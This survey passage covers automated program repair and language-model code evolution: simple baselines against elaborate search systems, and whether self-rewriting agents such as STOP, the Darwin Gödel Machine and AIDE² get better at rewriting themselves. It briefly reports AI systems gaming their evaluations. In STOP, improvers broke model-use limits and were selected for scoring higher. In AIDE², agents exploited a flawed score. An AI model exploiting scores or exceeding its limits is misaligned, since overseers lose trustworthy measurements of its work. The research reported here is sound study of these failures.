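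In 2014 Qi, Mao and colleagues built RSRepair, which repairs bugs as GenProg does but finds patches by random search instead of evolution. They compared the two programs on 24 bugs, and RSRepair needed fewer trial patches than GenProg on 23 of them.

A year later a different group, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), examined the patches themselves in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They found that some of the test scripts checked only whether the program exited normally and ignored its output. For 37 of GenProg's 55 repairs, no reported patch produced the right output even on the tests. Most of the other patches passed the tests but were still wrong. Of the 110 GenProg patches that produced the right output on the tests, 104 amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality, and some of the deletions opened new security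 holes.

Qi, Long and colleagues then wrote Kali, a program that can only remove functionality. The table compares it with GenProg, RSRepair and a related repair system, AE.

| System | Bugs reportedly fixed | Bugs with a patch that passes the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

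The first papers on GenProg reported 11 patches from its original version. Nine were wrong, and the two correct ones were for example programs of under 30 lines. Reports such as McDermott and O'Reilly's that it had repaired real web servers and utilities therefore probably overstated its success.

The reanalysis also suggests why random search did so well. Most of the bugs had only one failing test, so a half-correct patch scored no better than the original program, and selection could not favor it. Since so few patches from either system were correct, RSRepair's better results mainly show that it was quicker at finding patches that passed weak tests.

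When Qi, Long and colleagues strengthened the tests and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, it produced no patches. A better search probably wouldn't have helped much. A later repair project used a richer set of edits that could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg's edits could express only three of those patches. Prophet, which learned from successful human patches which candidates to try first, correctly fixed 14 bugs. So people improved the results by widening the search space and adding knowledge of how programmers fix bugs.

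Koza included software repair among the fields of his 76 human-competitive results. GenProg's history shows that a prize and a large benchmark don't guarantee that anyone has checked the output. It doesn't discredit the rest of Koza's list, because a circuit that passes at 101 frequencies has met a much stricter test.

### Random neural networks

The search for better neural-network designs was more successful, in that the networks worked. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network, the controller, to design others. The controller wrote each design layer by layer. The computer then trained the resulting network, measured its accuracy on images not used in training, and used that accuracy as a reward for the controller. The search tried 12,800 designs on 800 graphics chips. The best network misclassified 3.65 percent of the test images in a standard collection, which was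 about as good as the best human designs.

Zoph and Le compared their method with random search on a second task, in which the controller designed a component for predicting text. The controller found better designs than random search, so the search itself contributed to the gain in that search space.

Later researchers greatly reduced the computation such searches needed by fixing the network's overall layout and searching only for a small module that repeats throughout it. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested random search in one such space, used by a leading method called DARTS. Random search that abandoned unpromising networks early did at least as well as ENAS, another leading method, on both images and text. A second version saved time by having all the candidates share one set of weights. On text it reached a perplexity of 55.5, compared with the 55.7 reported for DARTS. Perplexity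 measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On images the second version came close to DARTS.

Li and Talwalkar didn't repeat Zoph and Le's original search, so their result doesn't show that the controller was useless. A better explanation for the result is that the newer search spaces contained few bad networks. Antoine Yang and two colleagues found in 2019 that the networks in such spaces had very similar accuracies, and that many search methods struggled to beat the average of randomly chosen networks. If nearly every candidate is good, most of the gain comes from the people who defined the search space.

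### Nine problems at $20 each

Language-model searches have many parts that may or may not help. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, works much like AlphaEvolve. Each prompt contains a parent program and several "inspiration" programs from its archive, and the system has tens of settings. Published comparisons often used different prompts for competing systems or left out simple methods.

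Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two methods that each fit in a single file of code:

- Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt about 2,000 times and keeps the best program.
- Conditioned sampling asks for 20 programs, then asks for 20 more while showing the model three earlier ones. It chooses those three at random from the programs that ran without crashing, whatever their scores. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing.

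Neither method uses scores to choose parents, although doing so has been the field's central idea since it began. Both use scores only at the end, to pick a winner.

The test used nine of the math problems from AlphaEvolve's first trial and gave each method a budget of $20 per problem. All the models came from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, whose training data ended months before AlphaEvolve's results were published, so they couldn't have memorized the answers. Conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four.

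A score of six out of nine is good evidence that the simple method is competitive, but weak evidence that it is better. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and some of the differences are tiny. They did tune ShinkaEvolve slightly, because it wasn't competitive at its default settings. A trial with OpenEvolve is harder to interpret because it used different models and failed on three of the nine problems.

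The pattern was similar on other tasks. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems when every method could write 50 programs. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions. In these competitions, however, the baselines needed an extra step in which the model debugged its code, because programs almost never ran on the first attempt.

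The simple methods did not match AlphaEvolve on the problem of spheres in 11 dimensions, where both baselines reached 438 and AlphaEvolve had reached 593. ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more help from experts, so it isn't clear which of its advantages made the difference.

### A better formula and better hints

One of the nine problems shows how much can depend on how people set up a search. Under certain conditions, a function and its Fourier transform can't both stop being negative very close to zero, and the task is to find a function that comes as close as possible to this limit. The score is an upper bound on a constant, and lower is better.

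Mathematicians had built such functions by adding four standard terms, and had reached a bound of 0.3523 by adjusting the weight of each term. AlphaEvolve used the same four terms, so it was searching for only three weights, because a condition on the function fixed the fourth. It lowered the bound to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines got the same result.

Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow eight terms instead of four, and rescaled the terms to avoid the numerical errors that larger formulas had caused. With the same $20 budget, every method now reached 0.3482.

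| Who or what adjusted the weights | Four terms | Eight terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians, using numerical methods | 0.3523 | not tested |
| Language-model search, simple or elaborate | 0.3521 | 0.3482 |

Changing the formula improved the bound by 0.0039, about twenty times as much as the search had improved it with the old formula. But the credit can't be split between people and the search in that ratio, because something still had to find good weights for the eight terms. The table doesn't show whether ordinary numerical methods would also reach 0.3482. If they would, the language models added almost nothing, but if they would get stuck, the language models added a lot.

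Gideoni and colleagues also deliberately shrank search spaces. In the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, the best packings have radii that sum to about 2.64, and their largest circles have a radius of about 0.13. When the researchers capped the radius at 0.1, no search method could find those packings, and all three methods stopped at 2.514.

Advice in the prompt can also have a large effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing suggested putting larger circles near the center, thinking carefully about corners and edges, and using particular optimization software. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. With only six runs, a split this favorable to the hints would occur one time in five even if they made no difference.

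The hints also seem to have suited ShinkaEvolve in particular. When Gideoni and colleagues gave the two baselines the prompt with these hints, both found worse packings than with the minimal prompt. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the developers had watched ShinkaEvolve fail and written the hints to prevent its typical mistakes. If so, some of the search's apparent efficiency came from the developers' experience with earlier runs.

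### Winners picked by luck

A noisy evaluator can make a search look better than it is, as Kramár's team found with AlphaEvolve's probes. The same thing happens with scaffolds, which several systems use evolution to design. A scaffold is the code, prompts and tools that turn a language model into an agent. It might have the model draft an answer, criticize it and try again.

Gideoni and colleagues tested scaffolds for questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. They used ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS, and independent sampling to design scaffolds around a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. Each method ran its scaffolds three times on each 2024 question and selected the one with the highest score. All the selected scaffolds scored more than 10 percentage points lower on the 2025 questions.

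The 2025 questions may have been harder, but a scaffold that people designed, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 points. It also beat every scaffold that the searches selected.

Chance explains much of the extra drop. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 60 attempts per question to reduce the standard deviation of a scaffold's score to half a percentage point. With three attempts, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points above the average by chance.

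More testing removes the illusion, but scoring one scaffold typically costs between $1 and $10. Gideoni and colleagues recommend testing every scaffold briefly and then retesting only the best fifth, which costs about half as much as testing all of them thoroughly. With this change, even independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a very simple human design, which asks ten times and takes the most common answer. Improving the evaluator therefore helped more than choosing a different search method, but only enough to match the human design.

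### Forty contests with equal budgets

Methods with the same budget in dollars or attempts can use different amounts of text. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (November 2026), Xu, Han and colleagues compared methods by counting tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Each method got 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem, worth about four dollars. Everything counted toward that limit, including the model's reasoning and any notes.

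The 40 problems came from programming contests in which no one knows the best possible solution. One contest asked for an efficient patrol route for a car with a camera. Each method could test its programs on five public cases, and the final score depended on hidden cases.

Best-of-N works like independent sampling. It writes many separate programs, never revises any, and submits the best. Independent refinement writes a program, shows the model the program's test results and error messages, and asks for a better version. After six versions it starts again from the problem statement. Xu and colleagues also built FlashEvolve, a more complicated version of refinement that usually continues from the best program so far, takes notes, and changes to a different algorithm when it gets stuck. For ShinkaEvolve, they used their own adaptation of the software.

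| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve port | 27 | 1,402 |
| Best-of-N | 96 | 1,426 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1,560 |

Independent refinement scored 158 points more than the port and 133 more than best-of-N (before rounding). It outscored the port on 32 of the 40 problems. In a separate batch with 50 public cases and slightly different scoring, it beat a port of OpenEvolve by 207 points.

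The port scored poorly partly because of its archive. Inspiration programs took up almost half of each prompt, so within its token budget the port could test only half as many programs as independent refinement. It also gained less from each program. Even with twice the tokens, it scored 108 points below FlashEvolve.

These results are strong evidence that revising a program is a good use of tokens on this kind of problem. Xu and colleagues fixed their predictions before each experiment, and they reported that the special features of their own FlashEvolve added no clear benefit. They also started every method from scratch. In its published results on these contests, ShinkaEvolve had started from programs that another agent wrote, so it is hard to tell how much ShinkaEvolve itself added.

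However, the advantage over best-of-N may not be general. On ten newer contests, held after the model's training data ended, best-of-N scored 75.2 percent of the best result, independent refinement 73.2 percent and the port 62.1 percent. With ten contests and three runs each, the two-point gap between best-of-N and refinement is weak evidence of a difference, but these results give no sign that refinement helped. The developers of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve might also get better results from their own software than an outside group did.

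### Replies from the defenders of search

The baselines that Gideoni and colleagues chose may have been too simple. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) object that these baselines did worse on the three problems that their own paper studies: circle packing, the Erdős problem about differences, and a problem about sums and differences of sets of numbers. This is true only when the baselines are compared with the better of AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on each problem. On the sets problem, for instance, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve and lost to AlphaEvolve.

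Their alternative, Hill Sampling, uses a model to generate up to 512 edits to the best program so far, keeps the best result if it is at least as good as that program, and repeats. This restores selection but does not use an archive. With small open models, Hill Sampling slightly beat AlphaEvolve's results on circle packing and the Erdős problem, and it did better than repeatedly generating edits to the original program. On the sets problem, all the methods they tried did about equally well.

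This is a fair defense of selection, but not of elaborate systems. On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues tried adding archives of good programs, separate populations, a preference for diversity and several other features. None significantly improved the result, and most made it worse.

In Beck and colleagues' experiments, the effect of human input varied by problem. Removing the starting program hurt the search badly on the Erdős problem, but not on circle packing. On the sets problem, the starting program was misleading because it was limited to numbers below 250, while the best known sets contain numbers that may run into the millions. In a separate run, they removed that program, told the model roughly what good sets look like, and used a different model. The result rose from about 96 percent of AlphaEvolve's score to 99 percent. Because they changed several things at once, the hint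 may explain only part of the gain.

A more promising reply is that earlier systems didn't let the model do enough. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) assigns each population to an agent that has a memory of its earlier work and can run its own experiments before submitting a program. One task was to pack items into bins as they arrived, using as few bins as possible. Item sizes ranged from 20 to 100, and each bin held 150.

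In one run, the agent generated 400 practice sequences and studied the standard rule, which puts each item where it fits most tightly. It found that 58 percent of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, where no item could fit. It then estimated how much space a bin with a given amount of room would eventually waste, and wrote a rule that minimized this expected waste. Its first submission used 5.4 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, down from 6.6 percent.

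Over five runs with each of three language models, the final programs averaged between 2.9 and 4.1 percent excess on a standard set of test cases. OpenEvolve's averaged between 5.0 and 5.5 percent, and the rule that FunSearch had found scored 5.3 percent. Peng and colleagues also found improvements on a factory-scheduling task. In a third experiment, AgenticEvolve recovered 11 of 12 formulas from data (some with negligible extra terms), while PySR, a modern genetic programming system, recovered one. Each method had only one run per formula, but the gap is large.

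Peng and colleagues then turned off the experiments and kept everything else, including the archive and the separate populations. On the bin-packing and scheduling tasks, the system was no longer significantly better than OpenEvolve with any of the models. This suggests that the experiments produced most of the gain. They didn't try keeping the experiments and removing the archive, so their results don't show whether evolution still helped an agent that could investigate problems for itself.

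### What a baseline can settle

A baseline can show that a particular feature added little on a particular task and budget. The evidence against large archives is now fairly good for runs costing between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars. It is weaker for long runs, in which simple methods might stop improving and an archive might start to help. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold for much larger budgets. They point to a later study by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs in experiments costing hundreds of dollars each.

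Unlike random edits in Koza's sense, which use no knowledge of programming, 2,000 random samples from Gemini draw on an enormous amount of human code. When independent sampling matches ShinkaEvolve, the credit belongs to the language model rather than the search, and partly to the people whose work the model was trained on. None of the comparisons between language-model methods measure how much the model and its training data contribute, because all the methods use such a model.

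Baselines also benefit from earlier discoveries, because AlphaEvolve's team had already shown which problems the approach worked on and how to score them. If a simple method later matches a result, the elaborate search wasn't necessary to reach it, but without the earlier work people might not have thought to try the simple method on that problem.

Some credit can't be divided. The search produces candidate programs and the evaluator scores them, so removing either one loses the whole result. Measuring credit by what is lost would therefore assign all of it to each. When contributions depend on each other this much, percentages like Lenat's are a matter of convention.

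Koza's claim seems more plausible if it counts only the extra effort needed for the next result. Once someone has written the evaluator, $20 and a short prompt may be enough to match a mathematical record, which is a high return on little extra human effort. But independent sampling can give the same return, so a high return doesn't show that the search method is good. The return also excludes the work that went into the evaluator and the model.

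A search applied to itself can most easily adjust its own settings, such as its archive size or how it chooses parents. In these experiments, such choices usually made less difference than the formula, the evaluator, or the chance to run experiments. A system that improved only its own search procedure would probably soon run out of useful changes and have a low feedback ratio. To keep improving, it would have to take over more of the work that people did here, including noticing that four terms were too few.

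## Whether self-rewriting systems get better at rewriting themselves

For gains to compound, a search that rewrites itself has to become better at rewriting. Eurisko never came close, because its edits to its own control code always introduced bugs. Since 2023, several systems built on language models have rewritten their own code and scored much higher afterwards. It is less clear whether they have also become better at rewriting themselves.

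### Evolving the variation operators

In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed meta-evolution, in which genetic programming evolves its own mutation and crossover procedures. Normally a person writes these procedures, and they stay the same throughout a run. But a crossover procedure is itself a program, which takes two programs and returns a new one. A second population can therefore consist of such procedures, each scored by the quality of the programs it produces. A third population can supply ways of changing those procedures, and so on with no fixed top level.

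The computing time needed rises steeply with each level. Suppose scoring one program takes a millisecond and a run tests 10,000 programs, which takes 10 seconds. Scoring a crossover procedure requires at least one such run, so testing 10,000 procedures takes about 28 hours. Testing 10,000 ways of changing those procedures would take about 32 years. A better procedure also has to help with many later problems to justify the computing time spent finding it.

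### A machine that waits for proof

A change that does well in tests may still do harm later. In 2003 Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had used self-referential statements. He explains in *2006* (2007), his overview of the history of AI, that the machine's original software includes axioms (statements it takes as true) about its hardware, code and environment, and a utility function, which is a formal measure of success such as total future reward. A proof searcher works through pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a proof that a particular rewrite will increase utility.

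In simplified form, the machine switches to a new program p only if it can prove that

U(switch to p now) > U(keep the current software),

where U is expected utility. The right-hand side includes everything the current software might do later, such as finding an even better rewrite. A proof therefore also establishes that waiting isn't worthwhile, which is why Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* calls such rewrites globally optimal. Even the proof searcher is open to change, if the machine can prove that it would do better without it.

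The proof requirement has kept the machine from practical use, because few useful changes follow from premises that anyone can write down. A machine might prove that one sorting routine always gives the same output as another and takes fewer steps. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which might help or confuse the agent depending on how its language model was trained and what task it has. Nobody has axioms that would prove which will happen. Some beneficial changes may also be impossible to prove beneficial, because of the limits on proof that Gödel discovered, and the machine would have to reject them.

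According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the proof-based design for self-rewriting systems had no feasible version until language-model agents arrived. Later systems still rewrote themselves but used testing instead of proof.

### Telling a better rewriter from a better starting point

Without proof, a self-rewriting system has to rely on its scores, which can rise even if it isn't getting better at rewriting itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with two versions of a system, A and B. Any rewriter, good or bad, gains 0.1 when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. A system that moves from A to B will seem to have become eight times better at rewriting, although its rewriter made no difference. A rewriter can also improve while its gains shrink, if the system has little left to fix.

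An old rewriter and a new one can be compared fairly by giving each a copy of the same system and the same budget, then testing the results on fresh tasks. Chen and colleagues call this a "swap test". A rewriter's productivity S is how much it improves the shared starting system. Comparing two rewriters gives only one proportional gain, g = ln(S₁/S₀), so measuring the feedback ratio k requires at least three generations of rewriter.

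### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that they called the improver. Given a solution to a task and a way of scoring it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the best one. An improver is also a program, so it can take itself as the solution:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

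Here L is the language model, and û scores an improver by its average results on ordinary tasks. In each round, the current improver rewrites its own code, and the new version replaces it. The model, the tasks and the scoring rule stay fixed.

The main task used strings of ten bits. Each string had a label indicating whether a hidden subset of the bits contained an odd number of ones, but some of the labels were wrong. A solution had to predict the labels of new strings. The average score on new instances rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-4 often reinvented known search methods, such as keeping several of the best versions instead of one. It also proposed genetic algorithms, many of which mutated random characters of code and had almost no chance of working.

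Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tried it on five new tasks without further changes.

| Task | Starting solution | Original improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
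| Dividing a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit task without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is good evidence that the rewritten program was better at improving other programs, since both improvers began with the same solutions and used the same model. But some of the gain was easy to find because the original improver was deliberately simple. With GPT-4, the original scored about 61 percent on the main task. A slightly more elaborate version written by people scored 64 percent by repeatedly improving the best solution so far. Zelikman and colleagues didn't think their system's scaffolds were better than those experts had designed.

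The researchers also point out that an improver can get better at ordinary tasks without getting better at improving itself. The experiments ran for only a few rounds and used a score that can't exceed 100 percent, so they can't show whether later rounds helped more than earlier ones. Some apparent gains were also false. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce limits on the use of the model, improvers that exceeded the limits scored better, so the search selected them.

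### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues applied self-rewriting to a coding agent and gave it an archive. Each round has four steps:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive. It favors agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
3. The software tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
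4. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The agent can change its tools, prompts and working methods, but the language model, the benchmark, the archive's rules and the method of choosing parents stay fixed.

The first agent could only run commands and view or replace whole files. Over 80 rounds, its descendants gained the ability to view selected lines, replace specific pieces of text, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full set it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain almost a third smaller. The search had probably picked an agent whose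 score was partly luck, though the 50 tasks may also have suited it.

The gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the original agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5 percent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23 and 33 percent. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original score on Polyglot, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 percent.

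Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what they contributed. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) collects the published scores.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Greedy version | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23% | 14% |

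On SWE-bench, the search gained 19 points with a fixed editor and 30 when the editor could evolve. On Polyglot, letting the editor evolve added five solved tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues report that progress with the fixed editor soon tapered off. These results suggest that self-application helped over the whole run, but the comparison isn't a swap test, because the two searches were soon editing different agents. The greedy version fell short of the full system by about as much as the fixed-editor version did, so ordinary changes to a search can produce differences of this size.

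The score without an archive may also overstate the value of archives. That version had to continue from its latest working agent even when an earlier one was better, which is a severe handicap. The greedy version did much better.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and a large amount of paid model use. The best score kept rising, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that it rose faster in later rounds. Their case for continued self-improvement assumes that rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks should also be better at rewriting itself.

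### Good agents with poor descendants

Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues examined that assumption in 2025 and found that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicted how well its descendants would do. Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore chooses parents by a different measure, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* calls "clade-level metaproductivity". The survey traces the system's name to Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants.

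Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out how the selection works. The software adds up the successes and failures of an agent and everything descended from it. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centered near the combined success rate, then edits the agent with the highest draw. With few test results the distribution is wide, so new lineages still get a chance. Here is an invented example:

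| Agent | Its own tests | Its descendants' tests | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved 6 of 10 | solved 20 of 50 | 26 of 60 |
| B | solved 5 of 10 | solved 35 of 50 | 40 of 60 |

A search that compared only the agents' own scores would select A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually select B. Its best agent, evolved with GPT-5 mini, matched leading human-designed agents on a related benchmark when run on the larger GPT-5.

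The weak link between an agent's score and how well its descendants perform undermines Zhang and colleagues' main reason for expecting better coders to be better rewriters. But good descendants don't prove that an agent rewrites itself well. Its code may be easier to extend, in which case a different rewriter would also have done well starting from the same code. The model and the selection method stay fixed, so the system can favor productive lineages but can't invent a better way of finding them.

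### Comparing failures before editing

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this way of choosing parents and changes what an agent sees before it edits itself. Liu and colleagues use three kinds of edit:

- *Clonal mutation* shows the agent a record of one task it failed, as earlier systems did.
- *Reaction-norm mutation* shows the agent its records from two tasks, at least one of them a failure, so that it can look for a common weakness.
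- *Cross-lineage hybridization* shows the agent how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. The agent adapts what it learns to its own code and doesn't copy the other agent's files.

Comparing tasks can make the cause of a failure easier to find. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of an agent's code, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only three of those parts, picking among those three raises the chance to one in three. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this in a simplified model. The proof assumes that the comparisons are informative, so the benchmark results are better evidence that the method works.

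The system raised its Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 percent with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model. The same scaffold scored 96.9 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The benchmark has 225 tasks, so a score of 93.3 percent leaves only about 15 unsolved and little room to see whether the system was still getting better at improving itself.

The language model, the selection method and the three editing procedures (the variation operators) all stay fixed. People wrote the new procedures, the kind of thing Schmidhuber in 1987 wanted a machine to evolve. The system made better edits than its predecessors mainly because Liu and colleagues had improved these operators.

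### AIDE² and the ignition test

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, comes closest to directly testing whether self-rewriting systems get better at rewriting themselves. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite the code of another, a research agent that writes and tests code for tasks such as training a machine-learning model. They kept a rewrite if it improved the research agent's average score on hidden data. Every version had the same budget per task, and the language models stayed fixed. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the rewrites, and Gemini 3 Flash powered the research agents being tested.

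In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. But the production agent also did all the rewriting, using each accepted version as the code to edit in the next round. Because the accepted versions did no rewriting themselves, the run couldn't show a system getting better at rewriting itself.

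Chance alone could produce several accepted rewrites. If every rewrite were exactly as good as the original and the grades differed only by luck, the second agent tested would have a 1/2 chance of getting the best grade so far, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. Chen and colleagues calculate that 99 rewrites would then yield 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2 acceptances on average. Srikanth and colleagues' main run had seven, and two further runs had four and two. Acceptances in the main run did not become more frequent either, with two among the first six proposals and five among the other 93.

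Tests on new tasks are much better evidence that the agent improved. The final version matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the original tasks. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four. In a separate test, the final agent exploited a flawed score in 32 percent of cases, down from 55 percent.

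Some of the changes clearly saved resources. The original agent's prompts contained the entire history of its work, while the final agent used short summaries. This made a typical prompt between seven and about fifty times smaller, depending on the benchmark, and left more of the budget for other work. The agent also added a rule to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but on the new benchmarks the rule never changed the agent's choice, so it was idle code much like that found in genetic programming.

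Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call the ignition test, which put the version from step 47 in charge of the rewriting. Three runs used that version as the rewriter and three used the production agent. All six started from the same research agent and lasted 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved rewriter and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs with the evolved rewriter got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent, but Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because results varied so much between runs.

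Even this small test's six runs would take 24 days one after another at the speed of the main run. Srikanth and colleagues say that a definitive answer would need more runs and a full set of outside tests for each final agent, which would be prohibitively expensive.

### Whether a frozen model must reach a ceiling

Most of these systems change a scaffold while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay frozen. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that such a system must eventually level off. Their argument runs as follows:

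1. Every result has a quality score V between 0 and 1.
2. Each round of revision raises the expected score by some positive amount η.
3. The gains therefore can't add up to more than 1 − V₀, where V₀ is the starting score, so they must shrink toward zero.
4. A new scaffold can let a frozen model reach results that it couldn't reach before.
5. For any given weights W, there is a ceiling V\*(W) that the model can't exceed with any scaffold it is able to build.
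6. The system therefore levels off at or below V\*(W), and going beyond that ceiling requires different weights or a different model design.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked the algebra by computer, and they present steps 4 and 5 as assumptions. They also don't claim that progress slows steadily, because a new scaffold might produce a burst of improvement before the system reaches the ceiling. They therefore warn safety auditors not to treat frozen weights as a guarantee of slow progress.

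The conclusion in step 3 follows from using a score with a maximum, not from frozen weights. A system that retrained its model every night would also level off on a test where the highest score is 100 percent. Shrinking gains on such a test can hide steady progress. If a system halves its failures every round, its score might go from 50 to 75 to 87.5 percent, so each gain is half as large as the last. A system could also stay at 87.5 percent but each round halve the resources it needs to reach that score, so its productivity would grow exponentially. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that a truly open-ended goal might have no maximum.

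Step 5 adds less than it seems to. Once every score is at most 1, the results a model can reach must have an upper limit, so V\*(W) exists by definition. The argument doesn't establish how high that limit is, which is the important question. A scaffold can contain any program the model is able to write, possibly including one that trains a better model. If that program counts as part of the scaffold, the limit could be very high even though the original weights never change, but if it doesn't, the argument leaves out one of the main ways a system might improve itself.

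Computability theory also sets only a loose limit on self-improvement. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) shows that however a program rewrites itself, it can't make problems computable that weren't already computable with the same resources. Lu adds that this sets no practical ceiling on improvement and doesn't limit its speed.

The argument assumes fixed weights, so it doesn't cover systems that retrain their models, such as TTT-Discover. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues agree that retraining can raise the ceiling. A ceiling for fixed weights therefore doesn't necessarily apply to AI systems in general, though retraining doesn't ensure that gains compound.

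The available data are consistent with a ceiling on the gains from repeated revision, but they don't establish one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had agents revise their solutions to 55 software problems over four rounds. For the stronger model, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. But the easier problems had already been solved by the later rounds, which would reduce the gains even without a ceiling. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also tended to shrink from one saved version to the next, but the same was true of 9,395 sessions by people working before AI tools existed.

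*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) is a more relevant test because its system rewrote both its scaffold and its strategy for rewriting the scaffold. With the model frozen, scores rose by 39 percentage points on BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks, and by 15 to 33 points on three other games. The system made no progress on NetHack, a much harder game. The model may have been too weak for any scaffold to help, but Zhou points out that the game also gave too little useful feedback to guide the changes.

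Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed a cleaner experiment but have not run it. It would use the same model and tasks to compare four agents: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. If the tool-writing agent alone kept solving new kinds of tasks, this would support the idea that a scaffold can extend what a frozen model can do.

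### Results from a common starting point

Chen and colleagues looked for fair comparisons in 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, and 23 of those reported some relevant comparison. Only four gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting points and budgets. The later improver did better in three of them, and Chen and colleagues classify the result of the fourth, the Self-Taught Optimizer, as mixed.

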